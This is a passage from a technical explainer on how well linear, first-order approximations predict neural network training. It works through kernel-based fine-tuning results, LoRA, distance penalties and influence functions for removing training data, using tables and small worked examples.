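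The product J Δθ works with any optimizer, since it uses the step the optimizer took. The kernel formula from the first section, −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) gᵢ, holds only for plain gradient descent. Momentum adds earlier gradients to each step, so the formula gains terms that pair the current gradient at x with an old gradient at xᵢ. If the network has changed enough in between, an old example can push the output in the opposite direction from its original effect. Adam changes how much each weight contributes to the kernel.

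For a squared-error loss, the telescoping model also expresses each output as a weighted sum of the training labels, plus a term from the starting outputs. These weightings depend on the gradients along the training path, and changing a label would change that path, so they don't reliably predict how the outputs would differ if one label were changed.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because it needs the gradient of the output for every training and test example at every step. Jeffares and colleagues expect this to be impractical for very large networks without further approximations.

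### Predicting one step of language-model fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a one-step expansion to explain how training a language model on one example changes its output on another. For a training example xᵤ and another input xₒ, the predicted change in the log-probabilities of all tokens (the items in the model's vocabulary) is

Δ log π(xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ),

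with a remainder that grows as η². G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at xᵤ. For ordinary fine-tuning, it is the model's probability for each token, minus 1 for the correct token. K is the block of the NTK that turns this into a change in the logits at xₒ, and A converts logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their probability-weighted average. For a response of several tokens, the contributions of the training tokens add up.

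Ren and Sutherland use the formula to explain a side effect of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. In an example with four tokens, training adjusts the logits directly, so K is the identity matrix, and pushes down the least likely token with η = 0.1.

| Probability before | Predicted change in log-probability | Actual change |
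|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.0096 | +0.0091 |
| 0.05 | −0.0754 | −0.0759 |
| 0.04 | −0.0764 | −0.0769 |
| 0.01 (pushed down) | −0.1794 | −0.1799 |

The step raises the other three logits in proportion to their probabilities, so only the most likely token gains probability after normalization. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in logistic regression.

To test their explanations, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During ordinary fine-tuning, rephrasings of the correct response became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while random word sequences only became less likely. During DPO, almost every kind of response became less likely, but the log-probability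 of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63.

These results support the predicted directions of change. The rephrasings are weaker evidence than they look, because an upward and a downward pressure of unknown strength could explain many different curves. The random sequences are a stronger test because their kernel with the training response should be close to zero, which leaves only the downward pressure. But the main experiments don't compare the predicted size of a change with its actual size.

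For their explanation to hold over many steps, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, which is weaker than assuming a constant kernel. They report checking this assumption on MNIST and on language models, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites the check in its own one-step analysis.

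Testing the predicted size of a single step's effect would take little compute, because it doesn't require computing K. A backward pass at xᵤ gives the gradient step, and a Jacobian-vector product at xₒ gives the predicted logit changes. One can then take the step and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. The earlier test on Qwen3-4B is the closest to this, but it changed only one layer and measured the effect on the same prompt that supplied the gradient, so it didn't test how one example influences another.

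Later papers have applied the formula more widely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which aims to stop models from refusing harmless requests, applies it only to the first token of a response to keep the analysis simple. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates new training responses at every iteration. Forecasting several steps ahead is harder with GRPO because the training data also depend on the weights. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that studies of individual updates miss the cumulative change in a model's behaviour, so it tracks the probabilities of the most likely tokens throughout training.

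### When one step is already too large

The loss gives the clearest example of a first-order prediction failing within one step. Take a single weight θ with the loss L = ½ λ θ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so a step of gradient descent changes the weight by −ηλθ. The first-order prediction for the change in the loss is −ηλ²θ². The actual change is

½ λ θ² [(1 − ηλ)² − 1] = −ηλ²θ² (1 − ηλ/2).

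The actual decrease is therefore the predicted decrease times 1 − ηλ/2. At ηλ = 0.1, the loss falls by 95 percent of the predicted amount. At ηλ = 1, the step lands on the minimum, but the loss falls by only half the predicted amount. At ηλ = 2, the weight jumps from θ to −θ and the loss doesn't change. Above 2, the loss rises. The first-order approximation can't predict a rise for a gradient step, because its predicted change in loss is always minus η times the squared length of the gradient.

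Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature of the training loss tends to rise until it reaches about this threshold, 2/η, and then stay close to it. The loss goes up and down from one step to the next but keeps falling over longer periods. A lower learning rate raises the threshold, but the curvature can then rise further.

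The loss can keep falling because a network has many weights, and the factor for a single step depends on the curvature along the gradient, which is usually below the largest curvature. Suppose 10 percent of the gradient's squared length lies in a direction where ηλ = 2, and the rest in directions where ηλ = 0.1. The weighted average of ηλ is 0.29, so the loss falls by about 86 percent of the predicted amount.

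With Adam, stability depends on the curvature after the optimizer has rescaled each weight's step. Adam takes larger steps for weights whose running average of squared gradients is small, which can make training unstable even where the curvature is moderate. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes sudden jumps in the loss to this rescaling.

### Errors in the loss and errors in the outputs

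A poor prediction of the loss doesn't imply a poor prediction of the logits. For a network with one output, the Hessian of the loss is

Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ″ JᵢᵀJᵢ + ℓᵢ′ Hᵢ ],

where ℓᵢ′ and ℓᵢ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output on example i, Jᵢ is the Jacobian, and Hᵢ is the Hessian of the output. Only the second part comes from curvature in the network. The first part remains even if the network is exactly linear in its weights.

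The small network shows how different the two errors can be. With v fixed at 2, w = 0.5, x = 1, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.82, the first step has the following effects.

| Quantity | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +0.1537 | +0.1466 |
| Loss | −0.01165 | −0.00036 |

The prediction for the output is about 5 percent too large. The predicted fall in the loss is 32 times too large and exceeds the starting loss of 0.00287. Putting the predicted output into the exact loss formula gives a change of +0.00017, which has the wrong sign, but the error is about 21 times smaller.

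These are the settings from the earlier example in which the linearized network diverged and the real network converged. For the linearized network, ηλ is 0.82 · 2.474 = 2.03, just above the threshold of 2. First-order predictions of its outputs are exact, but its loss still rises at every step. One-step output predictions can therefore be accurate for a real network near the edge of stability even when a linearized copy, trained at the same learning rate, diverges.

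The loss can also stay almost the same while many outputs change. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. They copied it at various checkpoints, changed one copy's weights by about one part in 100,000, and trained both copies on the same batches. For the copies made at step 2,000, the most likely next token differed in 35.7 percent of cases after 200 more training steps, but the validation losses were nearly equal.

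To first order, a weight change Δθ changes the average loss by the dot product of the loss gradient and Δθ. Because this is an average, increases on some examples can cancel decreases on others. The logits on each input change, also to first order, by J Δθ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights. The top token can change on inputs where its logit is only slightly larger than the next one. If the gap is μ, the top token stays the same as long as every logit changes by less than μ/2.

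### What a local derivative predicts about later steps

Liu, Xie and colleagues also tested whether a derivative at one checkpoint can predict how far the two copies will move apart. They differentiated the AdamW update, including the optimizer's stored running averages, and used the derivative to calculate how a small random weight change would grow. The calculation repeats the step three times at the checkpoint, on one batch. The sensitivity score measures the response in the last repetition, so it is not the derivative of the next 200 steps of training.

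The response over 200 steps was far from linear. In a linear system, a perturbation a hundred times larger would push the copies a hundred times further apart. But when the perturbation to the weights grew from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ of their size, the final separation barely changed. For perturbations to the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, the separation between the weights grew about sevenfold. Liu, Xie and colleagues therefore measured later separation by training both copies rather than extrapolating from the derivative.

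The score could still be useful for ranking checkpoints. The table shows how it correlates, across ten checkpoints from one training run, with the separation between the two copies' updates after 200 steps and with the growth of that separation.

| Measured at the checkpoint | Correlation with final separation | Correlation with growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity score | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Learning rate | 0.98 | 0.87 |
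| Size of the update | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Size of the gradient | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Curvature estimate | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The learning rate, which requires no derivatives, predicted both quantities better than the score did. Part of its advantage may reflect the stage of training, because it followed a fixed schedule. Adding the score to simple measurements reduced the error in predicting growth by 14.5 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from −3.3 to 30.7 percent.

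A second test used three training runs and predicted each one from the other two. Adding the score lowered the error by 4.0 percent for the final separation between updates and by 6.3 percent for disagreement about the next token. It raised the error by 4.1 percent for early growth and by 3.4 percent for the final separation between weights. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and with only three runs the significance test couldn't have given a p-value below 0.25.

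Liu, Xie and colleagues conclude that the score predicts where sensitivity concentrates, but these tests don't show that it adds much to what the learning rate and update size already predict. The score did help somewhat in choosing when to damp the optimizer. Damping at the checkpoints with the highest scores left the copies 7 percent closer together on average than the same amount of damping at the checkpoints with the largest gradients.

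## Is fine-tuning a pretrained model closer to linear?

Fine-tuning is often closer to linear than training from scratch, but how close depends on the task. In one set of experiments, a linear approximation at a language model's pretrained weights reproduced more than 90 percent of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning on short reviews. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, it reproduced only about a quarter of the gain. For CLIP image classifiers, it reproduced between 38 and 52 percent.

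The main reason to expect a better approximation in fine-tuning is that a pretrained model may already do much of the task. Training then has to change the output by a smaller amount, A, and the weights don't have to move as far. The earlier estimate of the relative error, ½ · A · ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖², grows with A.

Gradients at pretrained weights are also more useful than gradients at random weights. Fort and colleagues found that image classifiers linearized after some training learned far better than those linearized at random weights, and fine-tuning also starts from trained weights. Useful gradients help the linearized network reach a high accuracy, but they don't make fine-tuning linear, because the real network may reach a similar accuracy with a different function.

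### Fine-tuning a language model on a few examples

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, say that training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

- Linearization: at each step, the output changes by about the amount that the first-order approximation at the current weights predicts.
- Fixed features: the gradient of the output stays about the same as before training.

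The first condition alone gives the telescoping model, which uses a new Jacobian at every step. Adding the second condition replaces each of these with the initial Jacobian, J₀, so the function change over the whole run is approximated by J₀ times the total weight change.

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on 14 text-classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 examples per class and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data. To test linearization, they linearized the model at the pretrained weights and evaluated it at the fine-tuned weights, which is a same-displacement test over the whole run. The table gives average accuracies for seven of the tasks, with 64 examples per class and the Adam optimizer. The last column is calculated from those averages.

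| Task | Pretrained | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of gain reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 104% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| MR (sentiment of film reviews) | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
| SST-5 (sentiment on five levels) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
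| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI (the same question, other texts) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

With 16 examples per class, the linearized model did worse than the pretrained one on MNLI (43.6 percent) and SNLI (47.2 percent), although the same weight changes improved the real network on both tasks.

Malladi and colleagues also fitted a kernel model with the pretrained network's NTK, which amounts to training the linearized network. They report that this model could consistently solve 12 of the 14 tasks, and that fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on 8 of these. The thresholds for these counts are loose. The kernel model had to reach 90 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy, and the linearized model had to reproduce half of the gain from fine-tuning. For features to count as fixed, the average relative change in the kernel's entries had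 to be below 2, which would allow an entry to almost triple. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

Accuracy is also a loose measure of approximation error. On a two-class task, a linearized model could predict logit changes twice as large as the real ones and still classify most examples correctly, so the 93 percent for SST-2 doesn't imply a relative error of 7 percent.

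More training data did not consistently widen or narrow the kernel model's shortfall. With plain gradient descent, the shortfall on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, grew from 0.5 points at 16 examples per class to 8.5 at 512. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, it fell from 24.3 points to 9.0. The runs with 512 examples per class also had 32 times as many training steps, because the number of steps was proportional to the number of examples.

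### Why the prompt matters

In all these results, the model answered by filling in a blank. For a film review, Malladi and colleagues added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's logits for "great" and "terrible". The usual alternative is to attach a new output layer. Without a prompt, the kernel model fell much further behind fine-tuning, as these scores for 64 examples per class show. CR is scored by accuracy and QQP by F1, which combines precision and recall.

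| Task | Prompt, fine-tuned | Prompt, kernel | New layer, fine-tuned | New layer, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 69.2 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 48.4 |

The paper's theory attributes the difference to how much fine-tuning has to change. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks, so a good prompt turns the new task into a case of what the model was already trained to do. Malladi and colleagues assume that a wider pretrained model would do such a task better, and that an infinitely wide one would do it perfectly. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output then goes to zero as width grows, and they prove that fine-tuning meets both conditions for kernel behaviour in the limit. A new output layer doesn't satisfy the assumption, because the model wasn't pretrained with it.

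Malladi and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the tasks without kernel behaviour: TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA, which involves classifying opinions as positive or negative. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. In MNLI and SNLI, putting the answer "Maybe" between the two sentences made the text ungrammatical. Many MPQA examples were only a word or two long, so "It was great" didn't follow naturally. They offered these explanations after seeing the results, but a separate test supports them. When they removed "It was" from the sentiment prompts and left only the blank, the kernel model did poorly on those tasks too.

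Starting accuracy doesn't explain every case. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored close to chance on RTE, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, yet the kernel model still reached 66.5 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for fine-tuning. On MNLI, RoBERTa started well above chance, but the kernel model reached only 60.4 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour of this group of tasks a mystery.

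Training settings also affect how close fine-tuning is to linear. On AG News, which sorts news articles by topic, the kernel model almost matched fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam failed the linearization test. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have solved the task in the linear regime, but that choosing the rate with the best accuracy led to a larger one.

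They also derive a kernel for the early steps of Adam, when each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the loss. For one training example x′ with loss derivative g, the predicted change in the output at x is

−η · sign(g) · J(x) sign(J(x′))ᵀ.

In the small network v · tanh(w · x), with w = 0.5, v = 2, x = 1, x′ = 2 and a target of 1, this kernel is 1.5729 + 0.4621 = 2.035. At η = 0.01, the predicted change is −0.02035 and the actual change is −0.02034. The formula doesn't cover later training, when Adam's steps depend on a longer history of gradients.

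### CLIP image classifiers

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran the comparison described earlier on three versions of CLIP. In all three, the linearized model was less accurate than the real network on single tasks. The eight image datasets covered subjects including car models, satellite pictures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. The next table repeats the earlier ViT-B/32 results for the eight combined weight changes and adds results for the other two versions.

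| Version | Pretrained | Linearized, real network's weight changes | Real network | Linearized and trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 75.2% | 85.1% | 88.5% |

With the real network's weight changes, the linearized model reproduces 38, 48 and 52 percent of the gain. Only ViT-L/14, the largest version, would pass the 50 percent threshold that Malladi and colleagues used. Larger models may be closer to linear, but ViT-L/14 also started with the highest accuracy, so it had less to learn.

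The amount of training data may help explain why CLIP did worse than RoBERTa did on sentiment tasks. The largest training sets in the 64-example experiments had 384 examples, while image datasets such as MNIST have tens of thousands. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The linearized models trained directly were again the most accurate, by 3 to 6 points over the real networks.

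Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also subtracted each task's weight change to make the model forget that task while keeping about 95 percent of its accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. In ViT-B/32, this lowered average accuracy on the forgotten task from 48.4 to 24.0 percent. With the same weight changes, the linearized model's accuracy fell to 14.8 percent, although they again tuned the scaling factor separately.

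In a linearized model, reversing the weight change exactly reverses the change in output. In the real network, the second-order term ½ ΔᵀHΔ is the same for Δ and −Δ, so the two output changes differ in size. In the small network, raising w from 0.5 to 1 raises the output by 0.599, but lowering w from 0.5 to 0 lowers it by 0.924. The first-order approximation predicts a change of 0.786 in each direction. Comparing the two directions therefore checks for curvature without computing derivatives, although it misses errors of odd order.

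Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues show that adding weight changes from different tasks can work however nonlinear each change's effect is on its own task, although some researchers had taken the success of addition as a sign that fine-tuning was linear. Addition only requires each weight change to affect the outputs on its own task's inputs and not other tasks' inputs, which they call weight disentanglement. They measured how often the predictions on one task changed when they added a second task's weight change. In ViT-B/32, this interference was low near the pretrained weights and rose when they scaled the weight changes above their original size.

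### What LoRA changes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to fine-tune a model. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is the weight change:

W = W₀ + BA.

A typical weight matrix in RoBERTa-base has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. With a rank of 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so LoRA trains only 12,288 numbers for that matrix.

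Because B and A multiply each other, LoRA adds a source of error that has nothing to do with the network. If they start at B₀ and A₀ and change by ΔB and ΔA, then

BA = B₀A₀ + B₀ΔA + ΔB A₀ + ΔB ΔA.

A first-order approximation in A and B drops the last term. LoRA normally starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so that fine-tuning begins exactly at the pretrained model. With B₀ = 0, ΔB is just B, and

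BA = BA₀ + BΔA.

The approximation keeps BA₀ and drops BΔA, so changing A has no effect in the linearized model. Even if the network were exactly linear in W, a linearization in A and B would still be wrong whenever A had moved. Linearizing in W, with the full product BA as the perturbation, avoids this error.

To see how large the dropped term can be, suppose A and B are single numbers, a and b. The gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. If a starts at 1, it has the following values as b grows.

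| b | a | Share of the product ba that linearization drops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.414 | 29% |

The error stays small as long as b is much smaller than the starting value of a. It should grow sooner with Adam. The gradient for a is zero at the first step, but Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so a moves almost as fast as b from the second step. When b has reached 0.1 and a has reached 1.1, the linear approximation already leaves out 9 percent of the change.

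A LoRA variant with a nonzero B₀ keeps the term B₀ΔA, so A can contribute to the linearized model. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* chooses B₀ and A₀ so that LoRA's predictions come as close as possible to those of full fine-tuning. The derivation assumes that the linear approximation holds for both methods.

Malladi and colleagues use the same framework to explain why LoRA can match full fine-tuning. When one of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero, the LoRA gradient is a random projection of the gradient for the whole weight matrix. Random projections approximately preserve inner products if the rank is high enough, so LoRA and full fine-tuning start with nearly the same kernel. The argument applies only when full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour.

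The size at which a LoRA update breaks the linear approximation depends on how much the update changes the output. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) tested random updates in a small tanh network, drawing both LoRA matrices, A and B, from a distribution centred on zero. Each matrix's gradient is zero when the other matrix is zero, so a linearization in A and B at zero would predict no change for any update. They therefore expanded in the weights W instead.

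They compared the predicted variance of the output with the actual variance over many random updates. For a rank of 8 or more, the error was below 2 percent when the predicted variance was at most about 0.003 (a typical output change of 0.05). At a variance of 0.1 (a typical change of 0.3), the error exceeded 50 percent. The predictions were too large because the output levelled off, as tanh does. Fine-tuning updates all push towards the targets, so these limits may not apply to trained weights.

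### Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

One can keep fine-tuning closer to linear by making it costly to move away from the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the squared error:

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here θ₀ denotes the pretrained weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the small network with v fixed at 2, x = 1, w starting at 0.5 and a target of 1.5, training to the minimum changes the output as follows.

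| Penalty λ | Real network | First-order prediction for the same weight change | Relative error | Linearized, same penalty | Linearized, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.744 | 29% | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| 5 | 0.248 | 0.270 | 9% | 0.286 | 0.576 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1.5% | 0.052 | 0.576 |

The penalty makes the approximation more accurate by making the network learn less. At λ = 50, the output moves only 9 percent of the way to its target. The linearized model needs the same penalty. Without it, its output still moves all the way to the target, so a stronger penalty on the real network increases the difference between the two models' outputs (last column).

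Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the two models' outputs on the training data. Let E be the length of the starting error, L the largest rate at which the outputs change with the weights, and L′ the largest rate at which that slope itself changes. After training for a time t, the weights have moved at most

2LE · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ,

which never exceeds 2LE/λ. The gap between the outputs is at most

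2L²E · (4L′E/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ).

A larger λ shrinks the term with L′, which represents curvature. The 1 beside it remains, so the bound keeps growing with t even when L′ is zero and the network is exactly linear. This happens because the proof applies the penalty only to the real network. The theorem assumes squared error and continuous-time gradient descent. The bound by Plenk and colleagues for classifiers with a distance penalty doesn't grow with training time, but it requires a very wide network.

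The experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base, with AdamW and a cross-entropy loss. The penalty was switched off where it would work against lowering the loss. The results are for SST-2 at one point in training.

| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy of real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
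| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer. This is true for the strongest penalties, but the gap is larger at λ = 0.1 than with no penalty. The gap also changes unevenly on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. It is 1.06 at λ = 50, rises to 1.39 at λ = 5, falls to 1.25 at λ = 2 and reaches 1.47 with no penalty.

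The paper reports absolute output gaps without comparing them with how much the outputs changed during fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show the relative error. A gap of 1.71 is small if the outputs changed by 50 but large if they changed by 2. On SST-2, adding a penalty of λ = 50 cut the distance moved by a factor of almost nine but the gap by only 39 percent. If the function change had shrunk in proportion to the distance, the relative error would have become about five times larger. The function change probably shrank less than that, since accuracy stayed close to 90 percent.

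The KL divergences suggest that the two models still disagreed considerably. If the values are per-example averages computed with natural logarithms, 0.32 is about the divergence when the real network assigns a probability of 95 percent and the linearized one assigns 61 percent. The two models were trained separately, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in their weight changes.

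Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the linearized model to predict how well fine-tuning will work. They compute the kernel on 32 training examples before fine-tuning and take its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. When they trained layers 0 and 11, four datasets ranked in the same order by condition number as by loss on held-out data. But four datasets are few, and these differ in many other ways. Within a single dataset, the condition number predicted accuracy much less well. On IMDb, a film review dataset, it ranged from 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49 and 89.56 percent. They argue that a fair comparison must keep the type and number of trained weights fixed, which limits the measure's use for choosing which layers to train.

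## Do influence functions predict the effect of removing training data?

Influence functions accurately predict the effect of removing training data for logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, but their predictions are often bad for neural networks. The linear approximation seems to cause little of that failure. The standard formula holds only if training has reached an optimum and retraining leads to a nearby one, and neural networks usually meet neither condition. Researchers get much better predictions by differentiating through the whole training run, though this takes far more computation.

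### From one training example to a change in output

Suppose that training minimizes the average loss R(θ) over n examples and reaches the weights θ̂. To find the effect of one example z with loss L(z, θ), Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give it a small extra weight ε and minimize R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The gradient is zero at the new optimum:

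∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The optimal θ depends on ε. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n. The predicted changes in the weights and in the output at an input x are then

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

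Δf(x) ≈ (1/n) J(x) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Replacing J(x) with the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the predicted change in that loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other examples constrain the weights. In a direction where the average loss is nearly flat, they constrain the weights only weakly, so removing one example can move the weights a long way.

For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid forming it by solving H s = J(x)ᵀ with repeated products of H and a vector, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. Given s, predicting any training example's effect on that output takes a single dot product.

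For example, the small network v · tanh(w · x), with v fixed at 2, might have ten training examples, all at x = 1, with targets that average 1. Training with a squared-error loss brings the output at x = 1 to that average, at w = 0.549. We then remove an example whose target is 2. The slope of the output with respect to w is 1.5, so H is 1.5² = 2.25 and the gradient of the removed example's loss is (1 − 2) · 1.5 = −1.5. The predicted change in w is −1.5 / (10 · 2.25) = −0.067.

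| Input | Predicted change in output | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | −0.100 | −0.111 |
| x = 2 | −0.096 | −0.115 |

At x = 1, the prediction is 10 percent too small because H still includes the removed example and so overstates how strongly the remaining data constrain w. At x = 2, the curvature of tanh adds to the error.

The derivation depends on four assumptions:

- Training has reached an optimum. Otherwise, further training would change the weights even if no example were missing.
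- The Hessian is invertible. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, note that the Hessian of a neural network is typically rank deficient, which means that the loss has no curvature in some directions and H⁻¹ doesn't exist.
- The removal is small enough for a straight-line extrapolation from ε = 0.
- Retraining finds the optimum next to θ̂. A strictly convex loss has only one optimum, but a network's loss can have many.

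The usual remedy for a singular Hessian is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.001, damping hardly changes the predicted movement in a direction with a curvature of 1, but cuts it to 9 percent of its undamped size in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001.

### Logistic regression

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the weights, which has a strictly convex loss, so training can find its only optimum. They trained the model on 55,000 MNIST digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained it 500 times, each time leaving out one of the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on the test image's loss. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

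Koh and colleagues used the same kind of model for the group removals described earlier. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups designed to make the approximation fail, such as groups of examples with similar features or with a large influence on the same test example. The predicted effects still ranked the groups well but were generally too small.

The error at x = 1 in the small network shows how predictions can be too small and still rank groups correctly. If we remove a fraction α of those examples instead of one, the predicted change is 1 − α times the actual change. If α is a quarter, the predictions for all groups of that size are 25 percent too small, so the groups are still ranked in the right order.

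The ratio of actual to predicted effect differs between groups of examples when they affect different weights. Take a linear model in which 100 examples determine one weight and 10 others determine a second. Removing 10 of the 100 has 1.1 times the predicted effect, but removing 9 of the 10 has ten times the predicted effect. If the predicted changes are 3 and 1, the actual changes are 3.3 and 10, so the group predicted to matter less matters more. Koh and colleagues prove that predicted and actual effects need not be highly correlated in general. They found that the correlation rose with the strength of the L2 penalty, perhaps because the penalty adds curvature that remains after the examples are removed.

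A second-order correction removes most of this error. It recomputes the Hessian without the group and takes one Newton step, which would reach the minimum if the loss were quadratic. Its predictions were accurate on the four datasets where Koh and colleagues computed it, with somewhat larger errors on hospital readmissions. It needs a new Hessian inverse for every group, while the first-order estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members.

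### The fragility experiments

Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights on a tenth of MNIST. Training had not converged after 500,000 steps, and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping. They removed each of the 100 most influential images and continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

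Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks and found that this success did not generalize. They began with small networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because they could compute the exact Hessian for these. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing training data was 0.97 with weight decay (the L2 penalty) and 0.508 without it. When they widened a network from 8 to 50 units, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell considerably as they increased the depth to 8.

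For larger networks, they took the test image with the highest loss and removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the most predicted influence on it. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining, with the networks listed roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
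|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation falls with depth on both datasets. The networks also differ in size and design, so depth may not be the cause. With 40 images, a correlation has a standard error of up to about 0.16, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Weight decay raised the correlation for every network on MNIST but lowered it for three of the five on CIFAR-10. In the small convolutional network, the correlation began to fall once the weight decay penalty exceeded 0.01.

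The results also depended on which test images were used and which training images were removed. For the small convolutional network with weight decay, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It dropped considerably when Basu and colleagues removed training images around the 30th percentile of predicted influence instead of those with the highest predicted influence. Images near the 30th percentile have similar predicted effects, so small errors can change their order.

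Influence functions predicted the effect of removing groups of training examples far less accurately than they had for logistic regression. For a ResNet18 trained on MNIST, the correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 across group sizes.

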